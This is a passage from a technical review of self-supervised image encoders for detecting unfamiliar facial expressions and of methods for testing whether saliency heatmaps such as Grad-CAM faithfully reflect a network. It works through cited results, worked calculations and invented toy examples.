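Moon and Park (2023), in *SimFLE*, trained ResNet-50 encoders without labels on another dataset, AffectNet, which has 287,651 training faces. They then trained linear probes to recognise eight expressions. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. The probe on the SimCLR encoder reached 38.4%, and the best of the established label-free methods, BYOL, reached 41.6%. A network trained on ImageNet labels and then on all the AffectNet labels, with every weight free to change, reached 46.8%.

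Fano's inequality can turn the SimCLR result into a minimum amount of information. The test set has 500 faces for each expression, so H(Y) is 3 bits, and the probe was wrong 61.6% of the time. The embedding must then contain at least

$$3 - H_b(0.616) - 0.616\log_2 7 \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

about expression. This calculation is not in either paper and ignores sampling error, but the accuracy is so far above chance that the conclusion is safe. A SimCLR encoder trained on faces can learn something about expressions. Moon and Park used 224-pixel images, about ten times as many faces and every expression, so their encoder may well have learned more than the one that failed. Yang and colleagues report no such probe for theirs.

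The assumption about compression is weaker still. SimCLR's loss does not penalize storing extra information, but Yang and colleagues cite earlier work and assume that deep networks compress anyway. However, SimCLR's encoder output, h, retains plenty of information about rotation even when the training task rewards ignoring it. The projection head's output, z, comes much closer to the theorem's ideal. Yang and colleagues do not say which output their detector used.

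The paper's rotation experiment is a counterexample to full compression, although the paper does not present it as one. A network trained to predict rotation only has to output an angle, which is unrelated to the image's class. If the network kept nothing else, its embeddings would contain no information about the class, and its AUROC would be about 50% on every dataset. AUROC was close to that on cars, food and CIFAR-100, but it was 71% on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the network has to detect legs or a head to tell whether a horse is the right way up, and those features remain in the embedding. The embedding therefore kept some information about the labels even though the training task was unrelated to them.

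Yang and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that no label-free detector can work for every possible set of labels. This is right, because an encoder that discards any information can't detect a label based on that information. But that label may be one that nobody would ever want. A hospital or a carmaker can't use the theorem to determine whether an encoder misses its own classes, and the difference between the CIFAR-10 and face results shows that this depends on the images. Yang and colleagues also recommend adding a small number of labels to training so that the task is no longer independent of the classes, and this practical advice is easier to accept.

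### The heatmap as evidence

The heatmap figure's caption links the weak gradient around the eyebrows and mouth to the theory. The main text calls the figure "a visualized example" of an encoder that has not learned the features its labels require.

Yang and colleagues leave out most of what a reader would need to check this. They name Grad-CAM and the encoder but not the target or the layer, and they do not say how many faces they examined, how they chose the ones they show, or whether they normalised the maps. Their published code for repeating the experiments could settle some of these points if it includes the script for the figure.

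The unreported layer matters because the images are small. If the heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, as in most uses of Grad-CAM, a 64-pixel face gave a 2×2 grid. This grid size is calculated from the standard ResNet-50 design, not reported in the paper. A map that coarse can't isolate a weak gradient at the mouth. The preceding group of layers would give a 4×4 grid, with cells 16 pixels wide, which might roughly separate the mouth from the eyes, but Grad-CAM's averaging problem returns in those layers. Enlarging the input when making the map would produce a finer grid, but the encoder would then be processing images unlike those it trained on.

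The missing target is a bigger problem because the target determines which parts of the face ReLU blanks out and whether the map is directly connected to the detector's score.

Even a well-documented map would need a comparison, most naturally with the supervised classifier, which had the same architecture and detected unfamiliar expressions with an AUROC of 70.8%. Both maps would have to use a similar target, such as the similarity to the average embedding of an expression, since only the classifier has class scores. If the classifier's maps had been bright at the mouth and eyebrows for most faces and the SimCLR encoder's had not, the contrast would have suggested that the two networks respond to different features. If both networks had produced the same kind of map, the figure would not have helped explain the detection failure. Yang and colleagues show no supervised map, so readers cannot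 tell which is the case.

The AUROC table, which covers thousands of test faces and three splits, already shows that the detector fails. The figure suggests that it fails because the encoder responds to other parts of the face. That explanation would help an engineer decide how to retrain the encoder, but the figure is too poorly specified to support it and is equally consistent with other explanations. The case against label-free detectors on adjacent classes would be just as strong without the figure.

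### Better maps of other faces

Moon and Park also published Grad-CAM maps of face encoders, and theirs are easier to interpret. Their images were 224 pixels wide, so the last layer gave a 7×7 grid. They compared maps from three versions of an encoder and reported each version's linear-probe accuracy.

The simplest version used only BYOL, which trains the embeddings of two altered copies of an image to match but does not push different images apart. The full method, SimFLE, adds a second task, in which it hides 75% of the patches in a face and a separate network reconstructs them. It adds up a group of channels from the encoder's last grid and hides the patches with the lowest totals. The third version kept the reconstruction task but hid patches at random.

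| Version | Moon and Park's description of the maps | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL only | poor at locating eyes and mouth | 41.6% |
| With random hiding | somewhat better, misses some | 42.8% |
| SimFLE | best, often covers several features | 44.0% |

The encoders with better-looking maps were more accurate, which is some support for reading the maps as signs of what an encoder learned. But the differences in accuracy are small, and BYOL, in the first row, recognised eight expressions with 41.6% accuracy, more than three times the rate of guessing, even though its maps missed the eyes and mouth. Readers who saw only BYOL's maps, with a caption saying that the encoder lacked a strong gradient at the mouth, might have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing about expressions.

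The training method may also partly explain why SimFLE's heatmaps are bright at the eyes and mouth. Moon and Park found that these features were the hardest to reconstruct, so training favoured leaving them visible. A patch needs high activations in the encoder's last grid to stay visible, and they say that the encoder's channels adjusted accordingly. Grad-CAM multiplies its channel weights by activations, so if a layer is trained to be most active at the eyes and mouth, its maps will tend to be bright there, whichever expression the classifier is scoring.

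Each of these three encoders had a linear classifier added and trained with expression labels, so the heatmaps were probably computed from the gradient of an expression's score, though Moon and Park do not say so. If so, the maps show what the classifier uses, and a detector based on distances between embeddings might use something else. Moon and Park also judged the maps by eye, without measuring how much of each map fell on the eyes or mouth, and they show no maps from a network trained entirely with labels. Their figures therefore can't replace the supervised comparison missing from the study of the failed detector.

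The full SimFLE model sometimes labelled fear as surprise or contempt as happiness, even when its heatmap highlighted the right parts of the face. Fear and surprise both tend to involve wide eyes and an open mouth, so identifying the right regions is not enough to tell them apart. Adjacent OOD detection has the same difficulty, because an unfamiliar expression involves the same parts of the face as familiar ones.

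### When labels cause the blindness

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, is a companion to the label-blindness theorem and shares three of its five authors with the face study. It argues that training with labels can also cause detection failures. When every training image is of one kind, such as slides of colon tissue, the features common to all of them do not help tell the classes apart. A classifier that keeps only the features it needs will discard them, and may then fail to detect that a handwritten digit is not a tissue slide. The proof is nearly the same as for the label-blindness theorem, with the features of the image type in place of the features that determine the label.

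They tested detectors on 11 such datasets, five times each, holding out a third of the classes as adjacent OOD. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for ten of the datasets, leaving out one of rocks that they treat as an outlier. They used DINOv2, the self-supervised vision transformer described earlier, without further training.

| Network and score | New classes, same kind of image | Other kinds of image |
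|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, class probability | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-50 classifier, nearest neighbour | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive with labels, nearest neighbour | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 99.6 |

The last row has the same pattern as the SimCLR results on faces, with almost perfect detection of foreign images and weak detection of new classes. The networks trained with labels were better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting foreign images. This supports the idea that the training task determines which kinds of novelty a detector can identify.

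The gap in the face experiment could have come from either the training or the score, because the supervised baseline used class probabilities while the SimCLR detectors used distances. The table also helps separate these two explanations. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, changing the classifier's score from class probability to distance lowered the average AUROC for new classes by only 2.2 points. The method in the third row is closer to SimCLR because it uses contrastive training, although it uses labels to choose which images to pull together. It reached 78.0% with a distance score. None of the 11 datasets contains faces, but the results suggest that most of the gap on faces came from training without labels rather than from using distances.

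The evidence that classifiers lose almost all information about the type of image is less convincing. For the colon slides, the class-probability score had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight datasets of foreign images. (The abstract gives this figure as the result for handwritten digits, but the detailed results show 38.2% for digits.) The Mahalanobis score, applied to the same type of network, had an average FPR95 of 12.5%, so the network must have kept some information that distinguishes colon slides from other images.

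*Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that its experiments do not measure the mutual information, and that detection can be poor even when an embedding contains plenty of relevant information, because the score may not use it well. But elsewhere it treats poor detection as a sign of low information, which Fano's inequality doesn't justify. The same caveat applies to the earlier study, where an AUROC of 52% on faces sets almost no lower limit, and no upper limit, on how much relevant information the SimCLR embedding contains.

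The paper's remedy uses two networks. DINOv2 first rejects images that lie too far from the training set, with the threshold set to accept 99% of training images, and a network trained with labels then judges the rest. For the ResNet-50 classifier with the nearest-neighbour score, this cut the average FPR95 on foreign images from 25.8% to 2.5% but left it at about 64% on new classes. A label-free encoder can thus filter out foreign images well, but the results give no reason to expect it to detect a new expression.

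### The score's share of the blame

Yang and colleagues tried only two scores on the SimCLR face embeddings, and both measure distance to the training images. Research on supervised networks suggests that the choice of score can matter a great deal. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores across convolutional networks and vision transformers, four training datasets and three training methods. No family of scores was best in every setting. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best when OOD images resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less similar.

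The ranking of scores also depended on how the embeddings were arranged. In a well-trained classifier, the embeddings of each class tend to converge towards a single point, and these points spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured neural collapse in each network and found that networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70). They then used eight of these measurements to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new type of network, without any OOD images. Compared with always using the best single score, this reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%.

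In one experiment, they projected the embeddings of convolutional networks onto the directions with the most variance and discarded the rest, which improved many of the scores. Discarding part of an embedding cannot add information, so the improvement must have come from making existing information easier for the scores to use. A detector's poor result before the projection would therefore have been a misleading guide to what its network had learned.

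This comparison doesn't show that a different score would fix the SimCLR face detector, because all the networks in it learned from labels. SimCLR has no classes for its embeddings to collapse around, and it lacks the class outputs that some of the best scores need. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give good reason not to judge the embedding by two failed distance scores. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with an encoder that learned almost nothing about expressions, or with one that learned something in directions that both scores gave little weight. Their heatmap can't show which of these is true.

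## Testing whether a heatmap follows the model

Looking at a heatmap won't show whether it is faithful, even when the user knows its target, layer and normalisation. Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model's output depends on, not how sensible it looks to a person. Researchers have no correct map of a trained network to compare against, so they test heatmaps indirectly. They change the model and check whether the map changes, or they change the image regions it highlights and check whether the output changes.

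### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a model or any training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that these outlines look strikingly like some published heatmaps. The outline of a bird falls on the bird, so a person can easily mistake it for an explanation of why a network classified the image as a bird.

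*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed two tests to detect heatmaps that don't depend on what the model learned. The first, the model parameter randomisation test, replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and makes the heatmap again. The cascading version randomises the layer nearest the output, then the next one down, and continues until no learned weights are left. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the network learned.

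The data randomisation test compares heatmaps from a network trained on the real labels with heatmaps from one trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each shuffled-label network until it had memorised more than 95% of its training labels, although it did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for both networks, it doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

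Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomising it in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, gave nearly the same map however much of the network they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. For one bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate children's ages and from an untrained copy.

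In heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the image, the bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradients are random. A user who looks only at the size of the scores could mistake such a heatmap for a real explanation.

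Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that passed, but on one of their measures, structural similarity (SSIM), it scored close to the two that failed. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Grad-CAM maps are smooth enlargements of a small grid, so two of them may share large, nearly uniform areas even when their bright spots differ. This could explain the SSIM result, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test it.

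The weight test needs no labels, so a user can apply it directly to a contrastive encoder. For the face encoder, the user would make the same heatmap with an untrained ResNet-50. If that map were also weak around the mouth, the weakness would not be evidence about what SimCLR had learned. SimCLR training has no labels to shuffle, so the label test could only be used on a classifier added to the encoder afterwards.

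### What a pass is worth

A program that coloured every image at random would pass the weight test, because its maps would never match. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this problem arises when maps are compared using SSIM. If two maps are not negatively correlated, their expected SSIM is lowest when their correlation is zero, as it is for independent noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps can do better on the test for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

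Binder and colleagues also found that the weight test and an occlusion test ranked methods differently. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods when they scrambled the weights. But when they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the results showed that its maps had identified regions that mattered more to the prediction than those the other three methods had identified.

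Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any in the other. With random weights, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. They did not test Grad-CAM, but it also multiplies activations by weights, so the most active cells may stay bright when the weights are random.

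ResNets can also resist scrambling because their skip connections carry activations past the layers with random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals and the heatmaps barely changed. This similarity would count against the heatmaps in the test, although they correctly reflected a network whose behaviour had changed little. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a check for whether scrambling has any effect, but not as a way to rank methods that pass. This limit is sensible, especially for contrastive encoders, most of which are ResNets.

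Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question whether failing a sanity check should disqualify a method. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map highlights it. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. The method can then produce matching maps for the trained and untrained networks, and so fail the check, without being at fault.

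To tell these possibilities apart, they built tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image from an untrained one. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the kind of test it had failed before.

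This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. It may still be unreliable for ordinary photographs, where its map might look the same before and after training. Yona and Greenfeld's point also applies to faces that fill the frame, since a trained and an untrained encoder may both respond to the eyes and mouth. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that some effects of scrambling depend on how the program draws the random weights.

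Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model's weights. A method could pass and still highlight the wrong region, or give a region's contribution the wrong sign. Some later papers treat a pass as stronger evidence than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights did, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

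### Hiding what the map highlights

Deletion and insertion tests check more directly whether the highlighted regions matter. Deletion removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first and records the model's confidence in a class after each step. If the map is faithful, the area under the resulting curve should be small. Chefer and colleagues ran this kind of masking test on transformers. Insertion, which Lin and colleagues used to test COCOA, restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

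For example, two maps might rank the quarters of a photograph differently. The table gives the model's confidence after each quarter is removed.

| Quarters removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Order from map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When the points are joined with straight lines, the area under them is 0.275 for map A and 0.575 for map B. Map A was better at identifying the quarter that the model relied on most.

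A program can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place, so the masked images are themselves out of distribution. A face with a black rectangle over the mouth resembles nothing in the training set, and the model's confidence may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing mouth.

This problem is worse when the output is an OOD score. Any mask can make a face look unusual and raise its score, even if the detector doesn't use the region underneath. A deletion test would at least need masks of the same size and shape elsewhere on the image, to show how much of the change comes from masking alone.

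ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with pixels removed, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several heatmap methods performed close to random rankings on this test.

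But the retrained network is different from the one the heatmap describes. If the original relied on the mouth to recognise a smile, a new network trained without mouths could learn to use the cheeks. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and a correct heatmap would score badly. ROAR therefore tests whether the removed pixels contained information that other pixels lacked, not whether the original network used them. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, particularly for a contrastive encoder that needs hundreds of epochs.

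ROAD, "remove and debias", keeps the original network and fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels. This makes the altered images look more natural. It also addresses a problem with fixed fillers such as black, which can themselves affect the result, for instance because the outline of the masked area may reveal the object's shape. The filler is still a guess, however, and can produce an abnormal image, such as a face with smooth skin where the mouth should be.

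### One model, four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. Their classifier labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A DINOv3 transformer processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans.

They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a value darker than anything in the test scans, a value brighter than anything in them, or the scan's own minimum. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patches, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout, which makes the result depend on the class.

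| Order of removal | Dark | Bright | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

These heatmaps appear little better than chance when tested with the dark filler, but Grad-CAM does far better than a random order when tested with attention masking. Both tests use the same model and maps, so the difference comes entirely from the testing method. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the dark patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the model wherever they appeared.

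They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the strategy for removing patches. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second, or tied, under all four strategies. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap each time, so changes in their order may be due to chance. The largest change was in how far the best methods beat a random order.

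HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to a transformer that combines slices.

The target mattered even more than the filler. Attention maps don't depend on a class, so Poolpol and colleagues also made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by averaging the maps for the three classes and using absolute gradients. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. Among the class-independent methods, only a random order did worse. Averaging absolute values is only one way to remove the class, and they don't claim it is the best. But Grad-CAM's good results on class scores may not carry over to other targets, including those used for encoders without classes.

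The study covers one task and one model, which has an accuracy of 57%. Its two results tables also list different deletion areas for another method, GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, on what appears to be the same test. Attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled option, isn't available for a ResNet because convolutions have no attention weights to mask. Studies of ResNets therefore have to choose a filler.

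### Whether contrastive training improves the maps

Arrighi and colleagues asked whether networks trained contrastively produce more faithful heatmaps than ordinary classifiers. They compared cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, with the triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss. The supervised contrastive loss works much like SimCLR's but pulls together all images with the same label.

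They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of 66,865 photographs in 50 classes with detailed object outlines. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds. For the contrastive networks, they froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its embeddings and applied Grad-CAM to the classifier's predicted class.

They measured faithfulness with pixel flipping, a form of deletion in which a smaller area under the curve is better. The table gives averages over the five runs.

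| Training loss | CIFAR-10, pixel flipping | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet-S50, pixel flipping | ImageNet-S50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 95.3% | 0.17 | 89.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.27 | 94.8% | 0.10 | 85.9% |
| Triplet | 0.32 | 94.7% | 0.19 | 82.6% |

The pixel-flipping averages varied by no more than 0.01 between seeds, so the advantage of the supervised contrastive loss is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the heatmaps caused it. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the contrastive networks may be more robust to masked images, which would make pixel flipping a more reliable test for them without making their maps more faithful. A classifier trained with cross-entropy might keep giving overconfident predictions after the object is masked, making the area under its pixel-flipping curve large even if the map had ranked the pixels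 correctly.

Removing pixels in random order would help settle this. If the contrastive network also had a lower area with random removal, at least part of the difference would come from how the network responds to masking. The published results don't include this comparison, but they do include Eigen-CAM, which ignores the classifier. Its figures improved by similar amounts, from 0.36 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.18 to 0.13 on ImageNet-S50. This is consistent with a change in the networks, such as in their activations or their tolerance of masking, and not specifically in how well Grad-CAM explains a class score.

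The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. The supervised contrastive networks were trained with stronger image alterations, including colour changes and greyscale conversion, and on CIFAR-10 they were trained for 500 epochs instead of 200. Either difference could affect how a network responds to missing pixels.

On other measures the results were mixed. When Arrighi and colleagues added slight noise to ImageNet-S50 images, the supervised contrastive network's Grad-CAM maps were more stable than the cross-entropy network's, with an average SSIM between the old and new maps of 0.61 compared with 0.38. But the contrastive network's maps for different classes were also more alike, with an SSIM of 0.34 compared with 0.20, which is a disadvantage if the user wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

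The comparison with object outlines was inconclusive. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the object in 84% of images for cross-entropy, 85% for the supervised contrastive loss and 67% for the triplet network. Arrighi and colleagues consider the scores too noisy to rank the methods, since the standard deviations for the first two were 0.37 and 0.36. But a yes-or-no measure with an average of 0.84 has a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16) = 0.37 across images, so these figures probably describe variation between images, not uncertainty about the average. The triplet network's lower score may therefore reflect a real difference, though the gap between 84% and 85% is too small to matter much.

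The three losses Arrighi and colleagues tested all use labels, so their results can't show whether SimCLR, which is self-supervised, produces more faithful maps than a classifier. Their maps also explain an added classifier, not a detector.

### Maps that change while predictions don't

A gradient is a slope, and a slope can change sharply where the function itself hardly changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked this out for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. If x′ is a slightly altered copy of the image x, the difference between their gradient maps φ satisfies

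$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert \;\leq\; \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative H″ measures how quickly the slope changes. If it is large, a little noise may change the heatmap a lot, even if the predicted class stays the same. The formula covers only plain gradients in a very simple network, so it gives a reason to expect the same effect in deeper networks but doesn't guarantee it.

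Bhusal and colleagues examined adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction despite small image changes chosen to do the most damage. It made gradient maps sparser and more stable under random noise, but it also made them change more relative to changes in the network's output. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this measure of instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Smoothing the network's internal grids during training reduced it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, smoothing changed it only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for ordinary training. In a survey, 65 people found the smoothed maps more trustworthy, but this is evidence only about how the maps look.

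Grad-CAM maps can be unstable too. A heatmap should shift when the photograph does, but Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) show cases where it doesn't in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*. They chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed the weight test, and they added a training loss that encourages the maps to follow changes to the image. With this loss, the share of a ResNet-50's heatmap inside the box around the object rose from 54.8% to 71.8% on ImageNet, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

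The insertion area also rose, from 0.486 to 0.522, which suggests that the new maps showed somewhat better what the new network used. But the improvement in location was much more striking. A developer can therefore train a network to produce tidy heatmaps with little loss of accuracy, so tidiness alone isn't a reliable sign that the network reasons well.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers deliberately manipulated heatmaps. Some made imperceptible changes to images that altered the heatmap but not the predicted label. Others retrained a model to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

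Two networks can give identical outputs for every image but different Grad-CAM maps. For example, one could be a ResNet classifier and the other a copy with a constant added to every cell of one channel in its last grid, and with the classifier's bias adjusted to cancel the effect on the class score. The gradients are the same in both, but before ReLU, every cell of the copy's map is higher or lower by the same amount. If three cells had values of 3, −1 and −3 in the original, the normalised map would be 1, 0 and 0. Adding 3 to each gives 6, 2 and 0, which normalise to 1, 0.33 and 0. The middle cell is now visible, although both networks compute the same scores. This example is derived here from the Grad-CAM formula, not taken from a published experiment.

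Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, without manipulating the maps, that Grad-CAM can highlight a region the network can't use. They modified VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignored the bottom nine rows of a 14×14 grid, and trained it on ImageNet. Neighbouring cells overlap in the pixels they cover, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The right class was still among the network's five best guesses for 87.0% of images (its top-5 accuracy).

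Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. Grad-CAM often highlighted the hidden object. It gives each channel one weight for the whole grid, so if a channel helps the network recognise a visible dog, the map also highlights other places where that channel responds to a dog. They found the same flaw in most related methods. HiResCAM is the exception because it uses each cell's own gradient, which is zero in the ignored rows.

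This failure shows why passing the weight test isn't enough, but it doesn't apply to the last grid of a standard ResNet, where average pooling gives every cell equal weight.

### An impossibility theorem and its reach

The failures so far concern particular methods and networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores φ_j always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

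$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here μ describes the baseline, which may be a single black image or the whole training set. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

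The theorem concerns questions such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to the feature. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee better answers than random guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. As the feature goes from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But the score reflects only that overall change, so it doesn't show that a slight increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and can lower the second's.

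This worst-case result means that models exist for which any such rule fails, not that scores are useless for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in experiments with eight datasets. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs, which can outperform a complicated heatmap method.

The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete. It uses no baseline, its scores don't generally add up to a difference in output, and ReLU removes the negative ones. For a cosine similarity computed from pooled features, the scores before ReLU add up to zero whatever the similarity is. Grad-CAM comes closer to completeness on a ResNet classifier, where the scores before ReLU add up to the class score minus a constant. But the theorem requires completeness for every model in a flexible class,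 and this sum depends on having a single linear layer after the pooling. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which many methods explain correctly.

Grad-CAM isn't necessarily reliable just because the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients either, and they correctly describe the effects of very small changes but can mislead about larger ones. Grad-CAM has the same limit, and is also limited by averaging and by discarding signs. The theorem does apply to some maps of encoders without classes, such as those that COCOA makes with Integrated Gradients, if the encoder is flexible enough.

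*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related result about ranking correlated features. The result assumes only that equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees. If one face encoder relies more on the mouth and an equally accurate one relies more on the cheeks, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong for at least one. Heatmaps that change when a researcher retrains the encoder may therefore all be correct, but each describes only the encoder that produced it. The paper's examples are decision-tree ensembles and Lasso, a form of linear regression, so they don't show how often this happens with image encoders.

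## What a highlighted region does and does not say about a feature

A faithful heatmap with a stated target and layer shows how much each part of an image affects one number. Researchers studying a failed detector usually want to know something else, such as whether the encoder learned to tell a smile from a frown. Facial expression is a feature, meaning a property that varies between images, whereas a heatmap compares regions within one image.

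### One region, many features

A strong response at the mouth may be to skin tone, age or the person's identity rather than to expression. Two invented encoders show how misleading the brightness of a region can be. Each divides a face into two cells, one for the eyes and one for the mouth, and has three channels:

| | Eyes | Smiling mouth | Frowning mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
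| Encoder B | (0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |

Encoder A responds to smiles and frowns in different channels, so its embeddings separate the two expressions perfectly. Encoder B gives every mouth the same features, so its embeddings contain no information about expression.

When the target is the squared length of the embedding, Grad-CAM gives the eyes 4.5 and the mouth 2 for encoder A, whichever expression the face has. Normalisation turns these into 1 and 0. For encoder B, the eyes get 0.5 and the mouth 8, which become 0 and 1. The heatmap therefore leaves the mouth blank for encoder A, which captures expression, and highlights it for encoder B, which doesn't.

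Grad-CAM adds up the channels, which hides the switch from one channel to another, so encoder A's maps of the two faces are identical. Comparing heatmaps of smiling and frowning faces therefore wouldn't reveal the difference either. A target such as the first coordinate alone would reveal it, but choosing that target requires knowing which direction in the embedding represents smiling.

### Features without a single location

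A colour cast, camera sensor grain or drawing style can appear in every patch of an image. Suppose a warm tint adds 5 to every cell of a 49-cell heatmap, and the nose adds 1 to one cell. The tint contributes 245 to the target and the nose contributes 1, but normalisation subtracts the 5 that all the cells share, so the finished heatmap shows only the nose.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) created an extreme case of a feature without a location. They gave each image extra channels containing a random binary number, with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations changed only the colour channels, so two copies of an image always shared the number and the encoder could use it to match them. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photographs completely, judging by linear-probe accuracy. A heatmap of this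 encoder might still have a bright spot, for example because convolutions behave differently at the edge of an image, but the spot would not mark the feature's location, because the feature was equally present at every pixel.

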